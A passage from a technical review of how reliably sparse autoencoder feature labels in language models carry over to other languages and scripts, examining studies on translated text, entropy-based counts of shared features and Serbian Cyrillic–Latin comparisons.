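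How likely this is depends on how much Russian the SAE saw in training. Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty by $\lambda$ each time the narrower concept occurs, so the reduction is small for a rare concept. Absorption also requires the SAE to have a feature for that concept. It should therefore be more common in languages with enough training text to have their own topic features. Explanations based on a language's scarcity in the training data predict the opposite, with the most misses in the rarest languages. Comparing languages of different frequency could help separate the two explanations.

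The experiments by Chanin and colleagues can't settle the question, because they cover only the first letters of tokens written in the English alphabet. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports many features specific to one language, mostly in the middle and late layers. This meets part of the precondition, but a feature that only identifies a language is not enough, because absorption of "diseases" requires one that combines the language with the topic.

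Karne raises the related possibility that a more general feature fires in place of the one that missed, but leaves it for future work. The SAEs in that study were very sparse, with 10 to 20 active features per token. In Chanin and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 2B, the features that detected a word's first letter were cleanest in SAEs with about 25 to 100 active features, depending on the layer. Sparser SAEs tended to have precise features that missed many cases. Those tests used a different model and a spelling task, but they are a reason to expect some of Karne's misses to depend on the choice of SAE.

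Training an SAE on more text does not reliably reduce absorption. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million, and the smaller runs often had less absorption. The features also changed with more training. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a close match in the 500-million-token version, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. So one SAE's "diseases" feature may have a gap in Russian that another SAE for the same model lacks.

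### What the SAE leaves out

When a feature goes silent on a translation, its share of the content either appears elsewhere in the SAE's output or is lost. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a direction in the model's activity that represents disease, which a researcher could find by training a simple classifier on the model's vectors. Let $\mathbf{d}_i$ be the direction of feature $i$, $a_i$ its activation, and $\mathbf{e}$ the difference between the vector and its reconstruction. Then it is always true that

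$$\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{u} = \sum_i a_i\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}) + \mathbf{b}_{dec}\cdot\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{e}\cdot\mathbf{u}$$

The left side is how much "disease" the model's vector contains. On the right, the sum is what the features contribute, the next term is a constant, and the last is what the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose the left side is as large for the Russian sentence as for the English one, but the "diseases" feature is at zero. If other features make up the difference, the cause looks like absorption. If the last term does, the content is in the model but no feature captures it. If the left side is itself smaller in Russian, the model represents disease more weakly along this direction, and the feature may simply have dropped below its threshold. (A classifier trained only on English could mislead here, because the model may use a somewhat different direction for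 Russian.)

The last term, the reconstruction error, can be large. Qian and Scherrer measured its length relative to that of the original vector, in prompts that mostly asked for translations. It was 4 to 10% for the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs they used, 27 to 55% for those on Qwen3.5-9B and 45 to 74% for Llama Scope. They took these measurements at the last token of the prompt, which is part of a fixed template, and report them by model, so the figures don't show how well the SAEs reconstruct words in different languages.

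Low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder's features capture a particular signal, and a label can't describe a signal that no small set of features reproduces. In gemma-3-4b-pt, Qian and Scherrer took the model's vector from a prompt that asks for an English translation and copied it into a prompt that asks for another language. At around layer 16, this switched most outputs to English. They then tried to produce the same switch by suppressing features for the original language and adding features for English, after checking by hand what each feature responded to. Copying the vectors produced English in 76 to 97% of cases, but changing the features left the share at 0 to 5%, the same as without any intervention, even though the reconstruction at those layers was good. The researchers acknowledge that the failure could come from the choice of features or from this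 particular dictionary. The signal also concerned the output language rather than a topic such as disease.

Lieberum and colleagues compared the loss of prediction quality across corpora and found the largest loss on Europarl, the multilingual one. This is the closest published evidence on reconstruction error by language, but it does not include figures for individual languages.

A proper comparison would also need a carefully chosen measure. Lieberum and colleagues rely most on the increase in the model's prediction error per token. Serbian in Cyrillic needs almost twice as many tokens per word as English (2.26 against 1.24 in Karne's sentences), so the same increase of 0.1 per token would amount to 0.23 per word in Serbian and 0.12 in English. Their second measure divides the squared reconstruction error by the error from always guessing the average vector. If the vectors for Serbian text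 lie close together, guessing the Serbian average gives a fairly small error, so the same reconstruction error looks worse than it would against an average over all languages.

Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Steering by Design*, built the SAEs needed for such a comparison. They trained two sets for Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, one on English Wikipedia and one on Wikipedia in several languages, keeping everything else the same, including the amount of training text (2.1 billion tokens). They argue that SAEs trained only on English represent rarer, language-specific features weakly or lose them altogether. As evidence, they report that the multilingual SAEs were better at steering the model's output into a chosen language while preserving its quality, though the gains were smaller on Llama than on Gemma. This is consistent with lower reconstruction error outside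 English, but steering could improve for other reasons, such as a cleaner separation between languages. Running both sets on the same translated sentences and comparing their reconstruction errors in each language would test the argument directly.

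## Features labelled by hand and looked at in several languages

The idea that a feature stands for a concept in any language owes much to three Anthropic papers published between 2023 and 2025. Anthropic's researchers chose features, read the text that activated them and named them, sometimes with the help of automatic labels. All three papers predate the tests of labels on translated text.

### A feature that follows an alphabet

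Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on a small one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. One feature fires on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. Farsi and Urdu are from a different language family than Arabic, but all three use the Arabic script, and the researchers named the feature after the script. So a feature can fire in several languages without responding to what the text means.

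A label that names a script is easy to check because Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, keeps scripts in separate blocks. The researchers used these blocks to estimate how much more likely each token was in Arabic-script text than in the training text as a whole. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic-script feature fired. That share was 25% where the feature was barely active and 98% where its activation was above 5.

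The same check also revealed misses. In a random sample, the feature failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and another Arabic-script feature fired in each of those places. When the tokenizer split a character into several tokens, the feature usually fired only on the last one, and a different feature fired on the first.

Over 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the script estimate. Misses and false firings both lower a correlation, so it allows only a rough guess at the miss rate. If both quantities were yes or no, then for something this rare the squared correlation would roughly equal the share of firings that are correct times the share of Arabic-script tokens that the feature catches. With 0.81 as the share of correct firings, the feature would catch $0.74^2 / 0.81 \approx 0.68$ of the tokens that fit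 its label and miss about a third. This guess could be well off, because the reported correlation used activation strengths.

Bricken and colleagues also ablated the feature. This made the model worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens and, in one example, better at predicting a full stop, which other scripts use too. They trained a second model from a different random starting point, and it had a very similar feature (a correlation of 0.91).

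The neuron that behaved most like this feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages. The researchers suggest that languages rarely occur together, so the model can use one neuron for several of them with little loss. Someone who saw only which languages the neuron responds to might call it multilingual, but the texts may have nothing in common except that they aren't English.

Bricken and colleagues say they cherry-picked these features because they were easy to analyse. They could search for misses only because a program can recognise Arabic script, and no such program exists for most concepts.

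### Six sentences about one bridge

About eight months later, Templeton and colleagues wrote that many features in the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet respond to the same concept across languages. Their clearest demonstration uses the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which comes from an SAE with about 34 million features on the model's middle layer. They took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. The feature fired strongly on all six sentences and had the highest average activation of any feature on each one.

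This result is good evidence that the feature can respond to the bridge itself. A shared alphabet can't explain it, and neither can the sound of the name, because the Chinese, Russian and Vietnamese sentences translate "Golden Gate", while the Japanese, Korean and Greek ones spell it out phonetically.

The test is also about the easiest possible, because each sentence opens with the bridge's name and then says what it is. The bridge is also famous enough to have its own feature, which many things don't. In the same SAE, the researchers found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model could list all of them. Concepts that appeared less often in the training text were less likely to have a feature.

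The researchers also listed the features that responded most strongly to the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". One fires on the word "bridge" in several languages, including Russian. Another fires on the word in the names of particular bridges, such as the German Königin-Luise-Brücke. Both fire in more than one language, and a labeller could reasonably call either one "bridge", but only the first should fire on a Russian sentence about an unnamed footbridge.

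Templeton and colleagues did not count how often a feature failed to fire on text that fits its label. They describe the six sentences as a basic check and leave the question to future work. They say such failures were difficult to measure because it is hard to generate text about a concept without bias, and because a feature may represent something narrower than its label suggests. They did measure how well the activating text fits the label, by having Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, rate about 1,000 activations of each feature on a scale from 0 to 3. These texts had all activated the feature, so the sample could not include a Korean sentence that fit the label but failed to activate it.

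Six sentences are also too few to rule out a high miss rate. If the feature missed 39% of all sentences about the bridge in other languages, it would still fire on all six sentences in a random sample about 5% of the time, since $0.61^6 \approx 0.05$. The researchers' sentences weren't chosen at random, so they rule out even less.

The word "many" is hard to interpret for a similar reason. About 12 million features in the largest SAE activated at least once on a 10-million-token sample. If only 1% of them carried over to other languages, the researchers would still have had 120,000 to choose examples from. In its announcement for general readers, Anthropic wrote that features respond to an entity's "name or description in many languages", but did not indicate how often they fail to.

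In the same paper, the researchers also tested features on programming languages. A feature for errors in code fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. Other features, which the researchers had chosen mainly because they fired on Python, carried over to some extent to Java but not to more distant languages such as Haskell. The researchers suspected that more abstract features span more languages, but the code error feature was the only concrete example they had found. Programming languages aren't a close model for human ones, since a translated paragraph keeps its subject in a way that two programs in different languages may not. Still, by checking several features against several languages, the researchers found limits that the bridge sentences could not have revealed.

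According to *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". A commenter on the post suggested ignoring any activation below about half of a feature's maximum. That would remove much of the irrelevant firing in English, but it could also make a feature look more specific to English than it is, because a response to Korean text at 40% of the feature's maximum would be ignored.

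### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to each answer.

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE trained to replace the MLPs by reproducing what they compute. It has 30 million features across all layers. For each prompt, the researchers drew a graph of the active features and their effects on one another, pruned it to the most important parts, and grouped the remaining features by hand according to shared meaning.

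The three graphs have much the same structure. Early features on the word for "small" capture its meaning as a size. Middle-layer features at the end of the prompt respond to the request for an opposite. Together, these activate features that promote words for "large". Separate features track the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and steer the model to the French or Chinese word.

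Lindsey and colleagues counted 27 features in the groups they considered multilingual. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts and 7 were silent on at least one. Each feature was presumably active on at least one prompt, or it would not have appeared in a graph, so each could miss at most two prompts, for a total of 54 possible misses. The 7 features missed between 7 and 14 times, which gives a rough miss rate of 13 to 26%. This rate comes from one sentence and from features the researchers had already judged to be multilingual, so it can't be generalized to a whole dictionary.

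Of the 27 features, 10 appeared in the pruned graphs for all three prompts. At least 10 others were therefore active in every language but were pruned from one or two of the graphs because they mattered too little. A feature can be active on a translated prompt and still matter much less to the answer than it does in English.

### Swapping features between languages

The researchers then tested the groups by intervention. They suppressed one group, added another, and looked at what the model wrote.

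| Part of the task | Features suppressed | Features added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Opposite" features at the end of the prompt | "Synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word | Size features on "small", "petit" or "小" | Heat features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | Early features that detect the prompt's language | The same kind of features for another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

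The first two swaps are the strongest evidence in the paper for shared meaning, because features taken from an English prompt produced correct French and Chinese answers. For the synonym swap, the researchers had to add the features at six times their strength in the English prompt, a level that never occurs in normal use. The answer changed at about four times the English-prompt strength in all three languages, so the features had a similar effect in each.

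These swaps are weaker evidence about when a feature fires. Amplification works even where a feature is inactive, so a Chinese answer shows that the later layers can use the English "synonym" features in a Chinese context, but not that a Chinese question about synonyms would activate them. Suppressing the "opposite" features gives better evidence about activation, but the swap combined suppression with amplification. The graphs also miss an important step, because the link between "opposite" and "large" seems to work by changing which tokens the model attends to, and the tracing method can't follow that.

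The features that promote "large" across languages often had stronger direct effects on the English words than on the French or Chinese ones, which depended more on extra, language-specific features. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has multilingual representations with English as the default output. Amplifying such a feature because of its English label might therefore have a weaker effect in French, or produce an English word in a French text.

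### Overlap on translated paragraphs

To find out whether the three prompts were typical, the researchers had Claude translate paragraphs on a wide range of topics into French and Chinese. For every pair of languages and every layer, they computed the overlap between the features that fired anywhere in a paragraph and those that fired anywhere in its translation. They computed the same overlap for unrelated paragraphs as a baseline.

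Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared more across languages. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more sharing than a smaller model, especially between Chinese and either English or French. These pairs don't have a common alphabet, so shared letters and spellings can't explain much of the increase. Lindsey and colleagues plot the results by layer and don't give a single number for the whole model.

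This was a clear improvement on using six sentences, because the researchers chose the text without first checking whether a particular feature would fire on it. The measure is generous, though, because it counts a feature as shared even if it fires on only one token in each paragraph. Like any measure of overlap, it also can't show whether a particular label holds.

The choice of cases also limits the paper's other results. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present the cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist, and call them "undoubtedly a biased sample". If the model processed a prompt differently in different languages, its graphs may have been harder to interpret, and the prompt less likely to appear in the paper.

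### The same task in a model's own neurons

Anthropic's models are closed, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replicated the antonym case in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model, using the model's own MLP neurons instead of features from a trained dictionary. This makes it less likely that the structure is an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder or exists only in Anthropic's models.

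They also replaced some of the manual reading with a score. They sorted the prompts by some property and calculated how often a neuron contributed more to the answer on a prompt with the property than on one without it. A perfect detector scores 1 and an uninformative neuron 0.5. If the property were a concept and the prompts came in several languages, a neuron that contributed only in English would score lower because it would miss the concept in the other languages. Looking only at examples on which the neuron fires would not reveal this problem.

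The score measures a neuron's contribution to the answer, which its label may not describe. In a separate test on addition, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that contributed almost exclusively when the sum ended in 7 (a score of 0.99), but its automatic description was about years in texts on US presidents and historical timelines.

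## Activation measured on translated text

Six sentences about one bridge and 27 hand-picked features are too few to show how a whole dictionary behaves. That requires running thousands of features over the same text in several languages, which several groups have done with open models since 2025. Most of them were studying how models handle languages and paid little attention to labels, but their results matter here because a label can't hold in Hindi if its feature doesn't activate on Hindi translations.

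### The strongest English phrases, translated

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure activation on translated text, in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*. They used Gemma 2 2B with 16,384-feature Gemma Scope SAEs at all 26 layers. They took English Neuronpedia snippets on which a feature reached at least 80% of its highest activation, and kept the most strongly activating token and three tokens on either side. They then translated these seven-token phrases into nine languages with the open Helsinki-NLP models, which produced about six million phrases.

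They then averaged each feature's activation over its phrases and compared two groups of languages. Chinese, Russian, Spanish and Italian are "high-resource" languages, meaning that plenty of text exists to train on. Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi are "medium-to-low resource". For each layer $l$, the gap between the group averages is

$$\Delta A_l = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{high}} - \bar{A}_{\text{med-low}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{high}}} \times 100$$

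The gap peaked at 26.27% at layer 6 and was 19.89% at layer 25, the last layer. Sin and colleagues interpret this as a large disparity in the early layers that shrinks but persists in the deeper ones. But the gap was smallest at layer 0 (18.06%), and after falling to about 20.5% in the middle of the model, it rose again to 23.67% at layer 19.

It is also unclear what the published gaps are percentages of. The same paper gives each language's activation, averaged over all layers, as a fraction of the English level, ranging from 0.05 to 0.57. If the fractions are listed in the order in which the paper introduces the languages, they average 0.44 for the high-resource group and 0.21 for the other. The formula would then give a gap of 52%, but the published gaps average 22.6, close to the 23-point difference between the two averages. The published figures are therefore probably percentages of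 the English level, which would make the relative gap between the groups about twice the headline number.

On the same reading, the average fall from English to the high-resource languages, 56 points, is more than twice the gap between the two resource groups. The grouping by resources also doesn't match the ranking very well. Spanish and Italian are highest (0.57 and 0.56), but Indonesian (0.43) and Catalan (0.35) come ahead of Chinese (0.33) and Russian (0.30), with Hindi, Malayalam and Marathi far behind at 0.12 or less. The top four languages all use the Latin alphabet, and closeness to English in script and shared vocabulary would explain the order at least as well as the amount of training text.

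### Why a peak phrase scores lower after any rewording

Part of the drop in activation would have happened even if the phrases had been reworded in the same language. Sin and colleagues selected each phrase because its activation was near the feature's maximum. Activation that high comes partly from the phrase's content and partly from accidents of wording, such as a particular name or an unusual verb. Rewording keeps the content but loses some of the accidents, so the new phrase will usually activate the feature less. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

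The size of the effect is easy to work out under simple assumptions. Suppose a feature's activation on phrases with the right content has the same average $\mu$ and the same spread in every language, and that activations on a phrase and on its rewording have a correlation of $\rho$. If the English phrase has activation $x$, and both are normally distributed, the expected activation $y$ of the rewording is

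$$E[y \mid x] = \mu + \rho\,(x - \mu)$$

Take an average of 50 and a selected phrase at 110:

| Correlation with the original phrase | Expected activation after rewording | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 62 | 44% |

An English paraphrase might be near the top row, a good Spanish translation near the middle and a poor Malayalam translation near the bottom. The falls in activation differ a lot, even though in this example the feature responds equally well to all the languages. Comparing groups of languages has the same problem, because $\rho$ depends on the quality of the translation, and translation software tends to be worse for languages with less text.

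Sin and colleagues did not run two controls that would help explain the fall. Testing English paraphrases of the same phrases would have shown how much of it comes from rewording. The other control would reverse the selection, taking the Russian phrases that most activate a feature and translating them into English. If the English versions then scored lower than the Russian originals, regression to the mean would explain much of the fall.

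Regression probably doesn't explain the whole fall in activation. In the English test by Tian and colleagues, most features with well-scoring labels still fired on more than half of the newly written texts. That test counted firings and didn't measure their strength, but a fall to a tenth of the English level still looks too large to be caused by rewording alone. It is unclear how much of the rest is due to the language and how much to bad translations.

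### What seven tokens and an average leave out

The phrases are hard to translate. Seven tokens are often five words or fewer, cut from a sentence without regard to its grammar. One of the EleutherAI snippets quoted earlier, "and a return of responsibility", is close to the best case. Others will begin in the middle of a word or consist of code and punctuation. Nobody checked the translations, and Sin and colleagues name translation errors as their first limitation, particularly for languages with fewer resources. Those errors would bias the result toward the finding.

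Some features should also stop activating when the text is translated, because the sample includes features for particular English words, spellings and grammatical patterns, the kind that Karne left out. Including them widens the gap, but the wider gap isn't evidence against the labels.

An average activation combines how often a feature fires with how strongly it fires. A fraction of 0.5 could mean that the feature fires on every translation at half strength, so a search for the label would still find them all, or that it fires on half of them at full strength, so the search would miss the rest. For the weakest language, the average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.17, probably taken across features. Fractions can't be negative, so most features must be close to zero and a few well above it. For example, these figures would result if 8% of features kept 63% of their English strength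 and the others didn't fire. For Spanish, an average of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.34 is consistent with many different distributions.

Sin and colleagues also don't state whether they averaged SAE activations over the tokens of each phrase to get a single number, as they did in a separate comparison of the model's own vectors. If they did, languages that need more tokens would automatically get lower averages. If a feature has an activation of 60 on one token and zero on the rest, its average is 8.6 over seven tokens and 3 over twenty.

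They also use that separate comparison to argue where the fault lies. They measured the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated directions) between the model's averaged vectors for an English phrase and for its translation. In the intermediate layers it was above 0.8 for most languages, and it stayed above 0.7 for Malayalam and Marathi apart from slight dips. Because the gap appears only in the SAE's output, they suggest that the model struggles to generalise to these languages and that the SAE only makes this visible. The evidence fits the opposite view, that the SAE is at fault, at least as well. Two vectors of equal length with a similarity of 0.8 still differ by 63% of that length, so a feature could easily drop below a threshold learned mostly on English. The researchers also give no similarity for unrelated phrases, so it is hard to tell whether 0.8 is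 high.

They do find that languages with lower activation score worse on three benchmarks, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.95. But this covers only a handful of languages, and scarce training text would lower both activation and benchmark scores. Their attempt to close the gap is more informative. They fine-tuned the model to move its activations on translated phrases towards the English ones, which raised activation at layer 20 by 88% for Malayalam. Accuracy in Malayalam rose from 26.3% to 27.8% on ARC-Challenge (science questions), but fell from 29.1% to 25.1% on MMLU (general knowledge) and from 29.4% to 27.0% on HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning). Random guessing on four-choice questions gives 25%. On this evidence, making English-selected features activate more strongly on Malayalam text did not improve the model's performance in the language.

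### Features that belong to one language

The other studies count features by how their activation is distributed across languages. The results range from a few hundred language-specific features among two million to a dictionary in which three quarters of the features are shared. Most of that variation comes from how the studies define "language-specific" and "shared".

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* uses SAE-LAPE, a method that adapts an existing score for neurons. The researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B over text in 15 languages and recorded the share of tokens on which each feature fired in each language. They kept only features that, in at least one language, fired on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the texts. A feature counted as specific to a language if its rate in every other language was less than half as high. Of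 about two million features across all layers, 540 qualified.

The 540 features that passed the filter mark a language, but the other features don't necessarily work across languages. The filter misses topic features that work in only one language, because a topic feature hardly ever fires on a tenth of all tokens and no topic appears in 98% of texts. For example, the first step would exclude a feature that responded only to Russian words for diseases.

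In the same study, for example, a language model labelled two layer 15 features that the method had classed as specific to English, and neither label mentions English. One describes conversational and narrative fragments, with filler words, hesitations and question-and-answer formats. The other describes structural elements of formal writing such as numbers, dates and punctuation. By the study's own criterion, this second feature fires less than half as often in Thai as in English, though a reader of its label would expect it to respond to dates in a Thai government report. The label isn't wrong about the English text, but it omits the restriction that matters to anyone using it on another language. The snippets the labeller relied on could hardly have revealed that restriction. Labels for the language-specific features scored about as well as SAE labels usually do, with median accuracies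 of 0.75 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, measure strength instead. They used the first 100 sentences of FLORES, a public collection of sentences translated into 200 languages, in ten of those languages. If $\mu_i^L$ is feature $i$'s average activation in language $L$ and $K$ is the number of languages, its monolinguality score is

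$$\nu_i^L = \mu_i^L - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{L' \neq L} \mu_i^{L'}$$

In Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, most languages had one feature with a score far above the rest, and some had two. For example, feature 13788 in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B is strongly active on Chinese and very weak elsewhere. Because the score is a difference and not a ratio, it favours features with large activations. A feature that averages 300 in Chinese and 250 elsewhere scores 50, while one that averages 40 in Chinese and zero elsewhere scores 40, although the second is the better detector of Chinese. The ranking is therefore useful for finding the most prominent language features, but it doesn't show how many features depend on language.

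Their most interesting experiment tests whether these features respond to words or to context. They had GPT-4o write sentences that end in a noun, then replaced the noun with its equivalent in other languages, for example ending an English sentence with the Spanish "galería". The Spanish features activated weakly on a French or Korean noun standing alone. When the noun ended a Spanish sentence, they activated more strongly, though less than on a Spanish noun, and the French or Korean features activated less. The effect was stronger in deeper layers, and stronger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The effect sizes are rough because there were only five sentences per language, but the direction was the same in all three models.

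So the features active on a word depend on the surrounding language as well as the word itself. If this is also true of topic features, tests on isolated words or seven-token fragments could give different results from tests on full sentences, but nobody seems to have checked this.

### What "universal" means

Most studies of shared features use entropy, which measures how evenly something is spread. Let $r_k$ be how much a feature fires in language $k$, out of $K$ languages. Its share of the total is $p_k = r_k / \sum_j r_j$, and the normalised entropy is

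$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

It is 0 if the feature fires in only one language and 1 if it fires equally in all of them.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, in *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations*, trained their own multilingual SAEs on layers 5, 13 and 21 of Gemma 2 2B and computed such a score for English, French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Layer 5 had the most multilingual features. Layer 13 still had many, along with features specific to each of the five languages, which the researchers take as evidence that the middle of the model does not work in English. They link the model's weak results in Arabic, on a task that asks who received something in a short story, to sparse feature activation and to a tokenizer that breaks Arabic words into fragments.

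*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), a follow-up by the same group, reports a different pattern across layers. The group trained small models on mixtures ranging from 90% English to equal shares of the five languages. In the 12-layer models, multilingual scores were low at the start, high in the middle and low again at the end for every mixture, and also when the training data had no English. The 4-layer models showed no such pattern. The two studies may not conflict, because they used different models and kinds of dictionary, and layer 5 of 26 is not really the start of the network. They do show that whether a statement like "middle-layer features are shared" holds depends on the model and the tool.

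Here $r_k$ is the number of 16-token sequences in language $k$ on which the feature fires, in a sample balanced across the five languages. The score does not depend on what the sequences are about, so it would be the same if the feature fired on French sequences about taxes and Arabic ones about football.

The largest published count is for Tiny Aya, a family of 3.35-billion-parameter models from Cohere Labs that covers more than 70 languages. *Inside Tiny Aya*, from a Cohere Labs community project, trained SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 28 of 36, using text balanced across 61 languages, and ran them on about 1,000 FLORES sentences in each language. In the general-purpose version of the model, about 76% of the features were "universal", meaning their entropy across scripts was at least 0.70. Another 6% belonged to one script, 1.4% belonged to one language, and the remaining 16% were mixed.

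The 76% is the share of features that fire at similar rates across languages, which doesn't show that 76% of labels carry over. For example, suppose 100 English sentences are translated into Russian, and two features each fire on 20 sentences in each language. The first fires on the same 20 sentences in both. The second fires on English sentences about disease and Russian sentences about sport. Both features have an entropy of 1, the highest possible, so both count as universal. On translations, however, the first has a miss rate of 0% and the second has a miss rate of 100%.

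A feature's entropy can be high even when its firing rates differ widely between languages. If a feature fires on 20% of English sentences and on 8% of their translations into each of four other languages, its entropy is still 0.94. Yet in each of those languages, it misses the translations of at least 60% of the English sentences it fires on. In general, if a feature fires on a share $r_{en}$ of English sentences and a smaller share $r_k$ of their translations, these rates alone prove that its miss rate on the translations is at least $1 - r_k/r_{en}$.

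| Measure | What it records in each language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-LAPE | Share of tokens on which the feature fires | Specific if very frequent in one language and less than half as frequent in all others | 540 of about 2 million features |
| Monolinguality score | Average activation | None; ranks features by score | One or two strong features for most languages |
| Multilingual score | Number of sequences on which the feature fires | None; entropy from 0 to 1 | Highest in the middle layers of 12-layer models |
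| Tiny Aya categories | Firing, adjusted so that each language counts equally | Universal if entropy across scripts is at least 0.70 | About 76% universal, 1.4% specific to one language |

Three of the four rows used at least some translated text. The researchers had the same sentences in every language and could have counted how often a feature fired on both versions of a sentence, but they pooled the sentences within each language first, which discards the pairing. Translation still helps them, because it keeps differences in subject from being mistaken for differences in language.

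Some universal features do have the same meaning across languages. Cohere Labs show one that fires on ordinals ("first", "second") in six scripts. It is unknown how many of the 12,504 universal features have a shared meaning like this.

### Some languages activate far more features

Tiny Aya also shows why counts like these need a baseline. About 645 features fire on an average Irish token, compared with about 398 for Welsh, 143 for English and 90 for Gujarati. Even without the two Celtic languages, the highest average is about 2.4 times the lowest. The researchers checked whether the tokenizer was responsible and found that languages whose words it splits more finely have, if anything, slightly fewer active features per token (a rank correlation of −0.16). The ranking also depends on the unit, with Gujarati moving up to the middle when features are counted per character. The researchers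 decline to interpret the differences, since more active features could reflect more processing, redundancy or an SAE that reconstructs a language from many weak features.

A feature picked at random is about 4.5 times as likely to fire on an Irish token as on an English one. A labeled feature could therefore fire as often on Irish translations as on the English text by chance alone, so the control with unrelated sentences matters most in a language like Irish.

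The imbalance distorted the project's categories. At first, a feature counted as language-specific if at least 60% of its firing was in one language, and Irish accounted for 752 of the 941 features that qualified. After the researchers equalized total firings across languages, 226 features remained, 93 of them Irish, and 40 of the 61 languages had one or none. The universal category is also distorted, for a different reason. The SAEs used 64 features per token in training but use about 140 afterward, because of how the learned thresholds work. The extra firings are weak and spread widely across languages, which pushes features into the universal category. The researchers trust the finding that shared features dominate, but not the exact figure of 76%.

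### The same words in another script

Irish and English share an alphabet. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) changed only the script. They used software to respell FLORES sentences from languages such as Hindi and Chinese in Latin letters, once with accents and similar marks and once without. They identified the language-associated features for each version separately, using the same entropy method as SAE-LAPE, and computed the overlap between the sets.

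In Llama 3.2 1B, overlap between the original and respelled versions was mostly below 0.3. For SAE features it was low at every layer, so the difference didn't fade in layers further from the raw tokens. For the model's own neurons, it rose to about 0.3 around layer 9 and then fell again. Even the two Latin versions of Hindi, which differ only in their accents, had largely separate sets. Overlap with English was near zero, which is less surprising because the method selects features that favour one language or a few.

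A low overlap could come from the selection method, because features near a cutoff can be selected in one run and not in the next. A second test makes this unlikely to be the main cause. When the researchers shuffled the words in each sentence and repeated the procedure, overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with their own scripts, such as Thai, Korean and Japanese, though it was lower for SAE features in several languages that use the Latin alphabet. Changing the letters altered the selected sets much more than shuffling the words did.

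Two larger models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, gave the same result, even though they translated the respelled text reasonably well. They could extract the meaning of Latin-script Hindi and still represent the text with a different set of language-associated features. So when a labeled feature doesn't activate on a text, that doesn't show that the model failed to understand it.

This result is no more than a warning, because Verma and colleagues studied only features that favour particular languages. A "diseases" feature would almost never be among them, and it might activate just as well in a different script. Respelling by software also produces text that few people would write, so the models may have seen little like it in training. Serbian avoids this second problem because people routinely write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

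## A controlled test of automatic labels in English, Russian and Serbian

Every letter of the Serbian Cyrillic alphabet has a fixed Latin equivalent of one or two letters, so a program can convert a text from Cyrillic to Latin without changing any of the words. For example, "болест" (disease) becomes "bolest". The two spellings have almost no tokens in common, but a feature that responds to the meaning of a sentence should fire on both.

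Sripad Karne, of Columbia University, has built two studies on this property. In the first, *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) ran 30 short sentences through five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and compared the features active on the last token. The average overlap was 0.58 between the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence, 0.54 between a sentence and its paraphrase in the same script, and 0.28 between unrelated sentences in different scripts. Changing the alphabet therefore changed the features slightly less than paraphrasing did. Overlap between the scripts grew with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. This study did not examine labels, but Karne's second, larger study did.

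### Four versions of 300 sentences

The second study uses 300 sentences from FLORES+, an updated release of the FLORES collection, with roughly equal numbers from news, textbooks and travel guides. Each sentence appears in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin script. Professional translators wrote the Russian and Serbian Cyrillic versions, and software converted the Cyrillic to Latin script.

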